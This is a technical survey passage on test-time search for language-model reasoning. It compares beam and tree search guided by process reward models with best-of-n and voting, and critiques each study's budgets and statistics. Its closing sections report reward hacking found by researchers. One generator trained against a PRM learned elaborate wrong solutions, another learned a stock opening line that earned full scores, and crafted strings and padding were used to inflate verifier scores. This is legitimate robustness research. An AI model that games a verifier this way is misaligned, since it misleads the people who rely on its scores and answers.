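In 2024 Snell and colleagues compared steering with selection by giving both the same generator, the same PRM and the same budget. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and tested on 500 MATH problems. To train the PRM, they drew 16 solutions to each training question, sampled 16 endings from every step, and used the share of correct endings as that step's label.

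With a budget of N, best-of-n generated N complete answers, and beam search generated N candidates at every step. One version of beam search kept a quarter of the candidates at each step and drew four continuations from each one it kept. Another kept only √N candidates. Both methods chose the final answer by the same score-weighted vote, so any difference between them came from the pruning.

At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often ended up less accurate. Lookahead search, with one or three extra steps, generally did worst. Snell and colleagues attribute these results to exploitation of the PRM, and note that their most powerful search method suffered most. A simpler explanation for lookahead, which they also mention, is that it considers fewer candidates. With three extra steps per candidate, a budget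 of 256 covers only 64.

They then sorted the questions into five groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. Averaged over all questions, the two methods were about level at the largest budget, which hides these opposite trends. The researchers explain the trends by arguing that the PRM is mostly right about easy questions, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its remaining errors, whereas on harder questions the generator needs help to find a right answer at all.

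If difficulty predicts which method wins, a system could choose a method for each question. With small budgets, this approach nearly beat best-of-n while using 16 samples instead of 64. However, the budget did not include the 2,048 attempts used to measure each question's difficulty. A more realistic version, which estimated difficulty from PRM scores instead of known answers, lost some of the benefit at larger budgets.

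### Padded solutions and misjudged steps

Some solutions found by heavy search end in repeated lines that add nothing, and others have only one or two steps. Both faults recur. In one published example, the question asks how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two conversion rates. The solution's score rises from 0.21 to 0.92 as it reaches the correct answer, 40. The solution then adds "And we're done!" and "And that is our final answer", and repeats both, with scores near 0.9.

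Those scores are reasonable, because this PRM estimates the chance of a correct finish, and a harmless remark after a right answer leaves that chance unchanged. The problem is the search rule, which doesn't reward stopping. Padding a right answer only wastes tokens. The very short solutions are a more serious problem, because a solution that goes straight to its answer gives the PRM few chances to detect a mistake.

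In another example, the PRM errs in the opposite direction, scoring correct steps too low. The question asks for the point on a line that is equally far from two other points, and the search finds the correct answer, (8, −2). The PRM gives several correct intermediate steps scores between 0.01 and 0.03, and the correct conclusion only 0.36. Beam search can keep such a path only when the competing paths also score poorly. Snell and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the errors are.

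### Plain sampling overtakes guided search

In their 2025 study of scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues measured coverage instead of returned accuracy. They guided each of two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, with an outcome value model and with a PRM. Every verifier started as a copy of the generator it would guide. They trained each value model on its generator's samples, 50 per problem on GSM8K and 100 on MATH, and the PRMs on the published *Math-Shepherd* labels.

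MATH problems range in difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5. The team ran two further tests, removing all Level 4 problems from the training data in one and all Level 5 problems in the other, then testing on the removed level. These are out-of-distribution tests, in which the problems differ systematically from the training problems.

Sample size in this study is the number of finished solutions. Beam search kept that many prefixes and generated eight continuations of each. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 points at a sample size of 1. It had fallen behind by a sample size of 16, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-model search at a sample size of 4. The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

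| MATH problems | Value model, size 1 | Value model, size 32 | PRM, size 1 | PRM, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

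The deficit at 32 generally grows with difficulty, and it is larger still when that difficulty level was missing from training. The PRMs did worse than the value models, perhaps because the *Math-Shepherd* data are noisy and lack labels for some steps.

At the same sample size, guided search uses more computation than repeated sampling because it generates eight candidates for every step instead of one. Its early lead at a sample size of 1 therefore comes from comparing roughly eight solutions' worth of text with a single solution. That lead might shrink or disappear if repeated sampling were given eight attempts. At a sample size of 32, guided search had generated about eight times as much text as repeated sampling and still covered fewer problems, so matching the computation would widen this deficit.

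In a second experiment, the team kept the number of finished solutions at eight and increased only the number of candidates at each step, so the verifier had more to choose from. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell, which independent scoring noise of equal variance would not explain.

These results seem to contradict Snell and colleagues, whose beam search lost ground on easy questions and kept its lead on fairly hard ones. Part of the conflict comes from measuring coverage rather than the accuracy of the returned answer. On hard problems, the extra coverage from repeated sampling consists largely of rare right answers, which selection rules often miss, as Brown and colleagues saw with 10,000 samples per problem. Some of the 24-point deficit on Level 5 might therefore never appear in returned accuracy. On easy problems, nearly every method generates a right answer, so the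 damage appears only when a wrong one is selected. The difficulty groups also differ, because MATH's levels reflect human judgement, whereas the five groups in the earlier study reflect the generator's success rate.

### Where the viable prefixes went

To find out why guided searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined value-model searches that kept 8 of 64 candidate prefixes at each step. They had the generator complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times elsewhere, and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection if, at some step, viable candidates existed but the verifier kept none, and to generation if the generator had written no viable candidate.

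The share of failures due to selection ranged from 77.1% (Mistral on MATH) to 88.6% (DeepSeekMath on GSM8K). In the two out-of-distribution tests, it was 84.3% and 81.2%. The team did not repeat the analysis for PRM-guided search, though they expected a similar result.

This test counts a candidate as viable if even one of its completions succeeds, so it probably attributes too many failures to the verifier. Suppose all 64 candidates at a step have the same 1% chance of success per completion. With 16 completions each, at least one of the 1,024 completions will almost certainly succeed, and the step will count as having a viable candidate. But there is a 28% chance that none of the 128 completions from the eight candidates the search keeps will succeed. The analysis would then record a selection failure even though every candidate was equally good. Success rates this low are most likely on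 the problems that the search failed to solve.

A separate experiment on only the first step gives firmer evidence. The team sampled up to 256 opening steps and compared the verifier with a perfect selector, which keeps a viable opening whenever one exists. As the number of openings grew, the perfect selector succeeded on more problems, while the verifier improved slightly, levelled off, or got worse, depending on the setting. Generous labels can explain some of the perfect selector's improvement, but not why the verifier would do worse with a larger pool. Keeping more openings narrowed the gap between the two, but even keeping 16 did not close it.

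The failures also clustered at steps where few candidates were viable, as Joo and Klabjan's bound on single-step risk predicts.

### Choosing prefixes partly at random

If the ranking is unreliable, a search can follow it less strictly. Yu and colleagues replaced the rule of keeping the top eight candidates with random selection weighted by score. A candidate with score v gets a weight of $e^{v/T}$, so a higher temperature T makes the weights more equal. They measured how often a selection step kept at least one viable prefix when one was available. The table shows the percentage-point improvement over the original rule for DeepSeekMath.

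| Problems | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Level 4, absent from training | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Level 5, absent from training | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

The last column is surprising because nearly uniform sampling kept a viable prefix more often than selecting the verifier's top eight did. At a temperature of 10, the highest-scoring candidate is at most 1.11 times as likely to be chosen as the lowest-scoring one, if scores lie between 0 and 1, as a value model's should.

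However, the measure favours variety because it counts a selection as a success if one prefix in eight is viable, and eight random candidates are less likely to share a mistake than the eight that a flawed verifier scores highest. The other seven may still not be viable, and a prefix that survives one selection must also survive the next. The team tested the rule at individual selection steps and did not report the coverage of complete searches that used it. Fully uniform random selection would also remove the verifier's guidance, making the search close to plain sampling with shared prefixes.

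Their other remedy was to complete each candidate once and have the same verifier score the finished solution. The search then ranks candidates by $\lambda r+(1-\lambda)v$, where r is that score and v is the original score of the prefix. The gains were largest at λ = 1, which ignores the original score, and ranged from 1.7 points on MATH to 6.0 on the unseen Level 4 problems. With equal weights, results on MATH got slightly worse. Scoring a single random completion thus guided the search better than scoring the unfinished solution directly. It also takes more compute, because the generator has to write a full ending for every candidate at every step.

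### More tokens for the same accuracy

Cinquin and colleagues tested a stronger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the PRM its developers released for it. Their 23 benchmarks range from primary-school arithmetic to competition problems. The table gives average accuracy and the number of generated tokens, relative to best-of-8.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1.0 |
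| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.8–71.9% | 2.5–2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Paired tests across the benchmarks found no significant difference between best-of-8 and either beam search or Monte Carlo tree search. Greedy search was slightly but significantly worse than best-of-8. Steering with beam search or Monte Carlo tree search therefore used more compute without a significant gain, though there is no clear sign that it did harm.

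One outlier pulls down the average for Monte Carlo tree search. It scored 31.7% on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Across the other 22 benchmarks it averaged 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8, which is still a small gain for eleven times as many tokens. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so a 30-question AIME exam counts as much as a far larger set.

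Raising greedy search from 6 to 20 candidates per step more than tripled its tokens and did not improve its accuracy. The team also designed a rule that decides at each step how many candidates are worth drawing. If m is the highest score so far, f the unknown score of the next candidate and c the cost of drawing it, the search draws again as long as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f-m)\big]>c .$$

The left side is the average amount by which another candidate would raise the best score. The search estimates it from the scores so far. If the PRM ranked continuations correctly, this rule would come close to an ideal search. Its two versions found high-scoring steps efficiently, but their accuracies of 70.5% and 71.4% were both significantly below that of best-of-8.

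Best-first search scored 46% because only 52.7% of its searches reached a finished solution, compared with about 98% for most other methods. It can keep going back to shorter prefixes instead of completing one. A variant meant to favour deeper prefixes finished 57.1% of the time and scored 48.1%. These results suggest that this search rule works poorly with these scores, but they are weak evidence of how often the PRM prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

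Unlike in the PaLM 2 experiments, beam search did not lead at small budgets here. The generator may be the reason. Qwen2.5-Math already answers 71.4% of questions correctly with a simple vote, so most of the benchmark questions are probably like the easy groups, where steering helped least. The study also used only one generator and one PRM.

### Scores near the end and scores near the start

Cinquin and colleagues then measured how well the PRM's scores predicted whether a solution would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other 21 benchmarks. At the last step, it was 0.71 on MATH and 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The team concluded that the PRM assigns credit poorly to early steps, which they think explains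 why Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished answers, had the best average rank of the tree searches.

Some of the decline would occur with a perfect verifier, because an unfinished solution has not yet determined its own outcome. Let v be the true chance that a prefix ends correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The covariance of v and y equals the variance of v, so if a share p of solutions is correct, the correlation is

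$$\frac{\operatorname{sd}(v)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

Suppose half of the prefixes have an 80% chance of success and half have a 40% chance. Then p = 0.6, the standard deviation of v is 0.2, and even perfect estimates have a correlation of only 0.41 with the outcome. A correlation of 0.37 early in a solution could therefore be close to the best possible. The 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence of verifier error, because a finished solution is already right or wrong and a perfect verifier would reach 1.

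Both figures also pool different problems. A PRM that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones would therefore show a positive correlation, but would be useless for choosing between two continuations of the same solution.

### A search that adds branches without pruning

Lu, Weng and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *OPTS-TTPO* that value-guided search beat independent sampling at equal budgets. They mainly used tree search to supply varied solutions for reinforcement learning, but they also tested it as a way of answering questions. The verifier was a *critic*, an outcome value model trained alongside the generator during reinforcement learning. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B after 400 training updates.

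The search works as follows:

1. The generator writes a complete solution, and the critic estimates the chance of success at each point in it.
2. The search looks for the point where a fresh ending promises the largest improvement. In the simplest case, the improvement is the critic's estimate at that point minus the value of the ending already written. If the estimate was 0.7 after the third line and the solution ended at 0.2, the search would favour returning to the third line.
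3. The generator writes a new ending from there, and the tree keeps both versions.
4. Each tree can receive up to three new endings. Any unused budget starts new trees.
5. The critic's values pick one answer from each tree, and the system returns the most common of these answers.

On 902 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, this method scored 66.5% with 8 rollouts per problem, against 65.5% for a majority vote over 8 independent samples. With 128 rollouts, the scores were 67.9% and 66.9%. Both leads are one percentage point, or nine problems. Another version replaced the critic's final estimates with checks against the true answers. This raised coverage from 73.0% to 75.6% at 8 rollouts and from 80.8% to 82.6% at 128, but a learned verifier doesn't have access to the true answers.

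The lead is small, but unlike beam search's lead, it did not turn into a deficit as the budget grew. The critic's training may have contributed. Yu and colleagues also trained their value models on the generator's own samples, but only once and only on ordinary solutions. The newer critic kept learning as the generator changed, and its training data included the endings the search had added. Lu and colleagues did not try a different critic in the same search, so their results cannot show how much the critic's training mattered.

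The baseline, a majority vote, was also easier to beat because it uses no scores, whereas the search uses the critic both to decide where to branch and to pick an answer from each tree. Selection alone can produce a gain of this size. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math, best-of-8 beat a majority vote over the same eight answers by 1.3 points without any steering. Comparing the search with a vote over independent samples, weighted by the same critic's scores, would have isolated the contribution of steering.

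Voting at the end clearly helped. When Lu and colleagues followed the critic's preferred path through a single tree, with no vote across trees, allowing up to 15 new endings raised accuracy by 2.5 points over a single attempt. This generator is right about 61% of the time in one attempt, so the search reached roughly 64% with up to 16 rollouts, less than a plain vote achieved with 8. Voting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the beam search of Snell and colleagues also ended with a score-weighted vote and still lost its lead.

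The most likely reason is that each score controls little of the newer search. In beam search, all the candidates are ranked together, so continuations of one overrated prefix can fill the beam, and the search never recovers the prefixes it has deleted. The newer search deletes nothing, and a misleading score wastes at most three new endings in its own tree. With 128 rollouts and at most four per tree, there are at least 32 trees with separate prefixes. A larger budget therefore adds more independent attempts without increasing the optimization pressure on the critic within each tree.

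### Which comparisons match computation

The four studies define a budget in different ways.

| Comparison | What the budget equalizes | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, beam search and best-of-n | Candidates per step and complete answers | Little, as both write about the same amount of text |
| Snell and colleagues, lookahead search | The same, with a charge for every step ahead | The charge is too high when a solution ends early |
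| Snell and colleagues, method chosen by difficulty | The same | The 2,048 samples that measure difficulty are free |
| Yu and colleagues | Finished solutions | Guided search writes about eight times as much text |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Nothing, but they report tokens | Guided search writes from 0.7 to 11 times as much |
| Lu and colleagues | Rollouts | A new ending counts as a full solution, so guided search writes less |

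The PaLM 2 comparison of beam search with best-of-n is nearly fair in the amount of text each method generates, and the budget in *OPTS-TTPO* slightly favours independent sampling.

None of these budgets includes the verifier's computation, unlike the FLOP counts that Wang and colleagues reported for DORA. A 7-billion-parameter PRM that reads each token once uses about as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter generator that produced it. Best-of-n with the same PRM needs similar verifier computation per token, so including it would change those comparisons little. Majority voting and repeated sampling use no verifier during generation, so a full count would favour them. If the critic in *OPTS-TTPO* needs as much computation as the generator, a fair comparison would give majority voting up to twice as many votes. Four doublings, from 8 to 128 votes, raised that baseline by 1.3 points,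 or about a third of a point each, so most of the one-point lead would probably remain.

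## Experiments that change or stress-test the verifier

Most comparisons of steering with selection keep the verifier fixed and vary the search. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same beam search with two different scorers. The generators were Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. A beam of width k kept k prefixes and drew k continuations of each, so the scorer ranked k² candidates at every step. At width 1, the generator wrote one solution with no selection.

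The first scorer was *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. It needs no training because the search uses the generator's own probabilities to favor the most predictable steps. The second was a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
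| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Search guided by perplexity did not improve Qwen's results and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. Search guided by the PRM improved results by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors at width 4 are as large as 3.7 points, so the individual losses are uncertain. The difference between the scorers is clearer, since switching from perplexity to the PRM at width 4 raised Llama's results by 11.1 points and Mistral's by 12.7.

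The gains are weaker evidence on whether steering justifies its extra computation. With a beam width of 4, the search generates up to sixteen candidate steps for every step of a single solution, and the team did not compare it with best-of-n or a majority vote at equal computation. They also did not test wider beams, because a width of 4 already took about a week on a GPU for one subject with one random seed.

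### Testing the limit on useful width

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast by the bias of a maximum. In their model, one of n candidates is correct, its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the n−1 wrong scores is inflated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, while the single correct score has no such advantage. The inflation equals Δ when the number of candidates is

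$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. Since a beam of width k ranks k² candidates, the corresponding widths are 1, 2 and 9. The paper concludes that search beyond this limit makes answers worse.

That conclusion does not follow from the model. If a pool of n candidates contains one correct candidate, a random pick is correct with probability 1/n. As long as Δ is positive, the correct candidate is more likely to have the top score than any particular wrong one, so the top-scoring candidate is always more likely to be correct than a random pick. The next table gives exact values for Δ = 2σ, where the limit is 8.

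| Candidates | Random pick, one correct | Top score, one correct | Top score, one in eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 71% | 71% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 59% | 81% |
| 80 | 1.3% | 35% | 95% |

Accuracy falls in the third column because the model includes only one correct candidate at any pool size, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the pool grows. A real generator's success rate does not depend on how many samples the system draws. With a fixed share of correct candidates and equal noise, accuracy rises steadily, as it did for best-of-n with equal Gaussian spreads.

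The proof has a related gap. Its upper bound on the chance of choosing a wrong candidate reaches 100% at the limit, where it rules nothing out. The actual chance there is 29% in the example. Replacing the square-root formula with the exact inflation also moves the crossover for Δ = 2σ from 8 candidates to about 28. So the model shows that picking out a lone correct candidate becomes unreliable as wrong ones accumulate, but it does not show that searching is worse than not searching. Dalal and colleagues concede part of this when they remark that search "may continue to help beyond" their limit.

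The experiment also did not test the formula, because the team measured neither Δ nor σ. They inferred the useful width from the accuracy curves, setting it at 1 for perplexity because no greater width helped, and at 4 or more for the PRM because width 4 still helped. Sixteen candidates would be within the formula's limit only if Δ/σ were at least 2.33. A scorer with that ratio would rank a correct step above a wrong one 95% of the time, which is a lot to expect of a PRM trained on mathematics and applied to medicine. If the real ratio was lower, the formula's limit is too strict.

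The formula can't explain the losses with perplexity either, since even a weak preference for correct steps should help a little. Llama's loss, if real, suggests that perplexity favoured wrong steps or gave them more variable scores. In the paper's case study of Mistral on biology questions, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections, so small errors could easily decide between them. The study also examined 25 questions that a single sample got right and the beam got wrong, and found that the beam's wrong paths had the higher scores. But a search that selects for high scores will usually end with a high-scoring path, whether its answer is right or wrong.

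### Verifiers with adjustable accuracy

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that set the verifier's accuracy directly. A simulated verifier looked up a program's true score and reported it with probability τ. Otherwise it reported the reverse, giving a correct program a 0 and a wrong one a 1. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K's word problems. The team compared best-of-n with a form of Monte Carlo tree search and with iterative correction, in which the generator revises its best program for up to ten rounds.

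Best-of-n improved linearly as τ rose. Tree search was the worst of the three methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply and was the best at 0.9. The paper therefore concludes that tree search needs a verifier that is at least 90% accurate.

This search needs such an accurate verifier partly because it rates each new step by the *highest* score among the finished programs that continue from it. If a hopeless step has five wrong continuations, the chance that at least one gets a false top score is $1-\tau^5$, which is 67% at τ = 0.8, 41% at 0.9 and 5% at 0.99. Averaging the five scores would reduce the effect of a single false one, so the accuracy threshold depends partly on the search algorithm.

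Chen and colleagues then replaced the simulation with real language models as verifiers, so the threshold can be checked. They measured each verifier's accuracy as the share of pairs in which the correct program scored higher than the wrong one. For right-or-wrong scores with ties broken at random, this accuracy equals τ. The table gives the results on Spider, where the generator's single most likely answer was right 62.3% of the time. "With execution" means the verifier also saw what each query returned, and any query that failed to run scored 0.

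| Verifier | Pairs ranked correctly | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, with execution | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, with execution | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5, with execution | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Perfect verifier | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

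GPT-3.5 with execution reached the 90% mark, but tree search was still a point behind best-of-n. Only the perfect verifier gave tree search a significant lead. One likely reason is that the simulated mistakes were independent, whereas a real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs. The team also measured pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of programs, but a search keeps finding new ones. The simulation also used the same τ at every stage, although Cinquin and colleagues found that a PRM's scores predict the outcome less well early in a solution. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to predict whether a given search will help.

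Improving the verifier helped more than changing the search method. Of 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, half involved a query that would not run. Scoring such queries 0 raised the model's pairwise accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%, and adding execution results to its input raised it slightly further. Together, the two changes raised best-of-n from 13.3% to 21.0% on Bird and from 57.5% to 65.5% on Spider. No change of search method with the same learned verifier came close to that gain on Spider, and tree search took at least ten times as long.

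With the fine-tuned verifier, tree search failed on 28 Spider questions that best-of-n answered correctly. In 17 of them, the verifier scored a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program. Iterative correction failed on 37 such questions, and in 15 of them it wrote a correct program and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

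### Spending the computation on checking

If better checking pays, a system can put its extra computation there. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, took this to an extreme with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from September 2024, which acted as both generator and verifier. For each question the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 200 solutions.
2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas, looks for errors, and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. The share of favourable verdicts is the solution's score.
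3. If the leading solutions score within 5 percentage points of each other and disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, by finding where they diverge and judging which side is right there. The solution that wins the most pairings is the answer.

LiveBench, in the table, is a collection of mathematics questions and logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Questions | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Chosen by checking | At least one of 200 correct |
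|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Checking beat the majority vote on all four sets. More votes would not have closed the gap, because 1,000 votes did no better overall than 200. The checked answers also slightly outscored o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

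On one AIME problem, checking solutions found an answer that voting would have missed. Only one of the 200 solutions was correct, while 124 agreed on the same wrong answer. Each solution's score was the share of its verdicts that were favourable. The correct solution scored 0.98, and the most common answer scored no more than 0.36. Two other wrong answers scored 0.76 and 0.52, so a majority verdict on each solution would have accepted three different answers. Comparing the scores instead singled out the correct one. This partly avoids the problem Iyengar found, that repeated calls with a majority verdict can make a judge worse, but it works only if the judge doubts the wrong answer more often than the right one.

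The pairwise comparisons mattered most where scores were bunched near the top. On MATH, the three best solutions averaged nearly 0.9, and without the comparisons the method got 457 questions right, fewer than majority voting did. Rewriting the solutions had a smaller effect. In a separate test on AIME problems, the verifier accepted 7% of wrong solutions with the rewriting step and 12% without it. Splitting a solution into parts and checking them in separate conversations raised the share of wrong solutions accepted to 14%.

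Zhao and colleagues also report that drawing more solutions made the verifier more successful, which they call *implicit scaling*. To rule out rising coverage as the cause, they looked only at questions with at least one correct solution, and accuracy still rose with the number of solutions. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to pass every check. In terms of the competition between tails, the very highest scores belonged mostly to correct solutions, at least up to 200 samples. However, to reduce noise, they excluded questions that the majority vote already answered correctly, which are the ones where a verifier could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The totals in the table include those questions.

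On LiveBench Reasoning, the method still chose a wrong answer to 40 questions for which the pool contained a correct one. On a set of 44 olympiad questions, it scored slightly lower than voting (22.7% against 25.0%), which the researchers attributed to an unusual question format. Each score comes from a single run, and a lead of four questions on a 15-question exam could be largely due to luck.

The method is also expensive. At 13,000 tokens per check, 10,000 checks use about 130 million tokens, which cost $650 per question at the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks cut this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier cut it to $12. With Flash checking Pro's solutions, the method got 7 AIME questions right, but on MATH it got 456, four fewer than a plain vote. Prices have since fallen steeply, so the ratio of fifty checks per solution matters more than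 the dollar figures.

### What process reward models overrate

All these experiments measure a verifier by the answers it picks. Two audits from 2026 looked instead for the features of wrong reasoning that PRMs score too highly. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, began by editing existing solutions. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, barely changed the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, which is what a good verifier should do. Edits that damaged the logic gave mixed results. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Deleting the question altogether lowered the Qwen PRM's score by just 0.07, so it seems to have scored many solutions with little regard to what they were meant to answer. (The paper's text and its summary statistics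 disagree about which PRM better notices a solution to the wrong question, so that comparison is best ignored.)

The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as its only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The generator had learned to write elaborate, mathematical-looking solutions that were wrong. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, as the generator learned to write a single stock opening line and stop. The researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and a text that makes no mathematical claim contains no mistake that would lower the score.

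One experiment tested how much of the Skywork gain came from style by rewording the trained generator's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy is so low that better reasoning can hardly explain all of it.

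Rewording ordinary solutions had changed the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. The comparison is loose because the two PRMs differ in size, but it suggests that a test on ordinary solutions can miss a weakness that optimization exposes.

These results overstate the danger for search. Gao and colleagues found that training against a verifier applies far more optimization pressure than choosing among samples. A generator this small can also barely solve AIME problems, so it had little chance to raise its score through correct solutions. In another test, the team used the PRM's gradients to construct 100-token strings meant to raise the score of any flawed solution they were attached to. The strings raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924, but they had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter version and failed on the Qwen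 PRM. A generator sampling normally would almost never produce such strings.

### Padding and the scoring rule

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used a stricter definition of failure. They edited correct solutions to GSM8K problems so that the final answers were wrong, and counted a failure only if the PRM's score rose. An automated search tried 45 edits, of several types and sizes, on each of 107 solutions.

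When they scored a solution by the average of its steps, the Qwen PRM failed 44 times, with a largest increase of 0.294. When they scored it by its lowest step, the PRM failed once. The cause was padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding m steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes its score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r).$$

If a wrong solution has five steps that average 0.7, adding five harmless remarks that score 0.95 raises the average by 0.125, even if every remark deserves its score. Adding steps can never raise the lowest score or the product of the scores, but a rule that uses only the last step would be highly vulnerable to a confident closing remark. A control experiment supports this explanation, since padding with no deceptive content also raised the average, while edits that only corrupted the arithmetic never did.

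The same PRM can be weak or fairly robust depending on how the search combines its scores, and no rule is safe in general. The lowest-step rule blocks padding, but it gave full marks to an empty solution in the training experiment. It also worked less well on harder problems. On MATH, Shihab and Afrin counted 19 failures with the lowest step and 41 with the average, although the largest increase with the lowest step was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the average.

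Failure counts can be misleading without the size of each failure. A second PRM, from the RLHFlow project, failed 645 times with the average rule, but its largest increase was 0.005, which is too small to matter unless two candidates are almost tied. Even for the Qwen PRM, only 3.7% of problems had a failure larger than 0.1, although 16.8% had at least one failure.

Fine-tuning the PRM on the discovered failures reduced the number of problems with a failure from 8 to between 2 and 4, out of 54 held out from the repair. The repaired PRM also ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably. But the largest increase fell only from 0.333 to about 0.2, and the scores became worse estimates of the probability of being correct. All the failures used in the repair came from one type of edit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired PRM would resist a different type.

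### What an audit can certify

Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing a given share of the known kinds of failure does not guarantee a proportional reduction in the danger. The repaired share limits how many serious weaknesses remain, but the worst one may be among those that nobody repaired. They illustrate this with an artificial map of 576 kinds of failure whose severities they had set in advance. Raising the repaired share from 55% to 82% left the severity of the worst remaining failure unchanged, at 95% of the original maximum. At 96% repaired, it was still 62% of the maximum.

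A guarantee about the worst case needs to say how far any possible failure can be from one the auditors have tested. Suppose that every tested failure now gains at most ε, that every possible failure lies within distance r of a tested one, and that the gain changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no failure can gain more than

$$\varepsilon+L\,r .$$

The algebra is simple, but nobody knows L or r for solutions written in ordinary language. The paper estimates L as the largest value observed, so the true value could be higher, and it measures distances for only 25 categories of edit.

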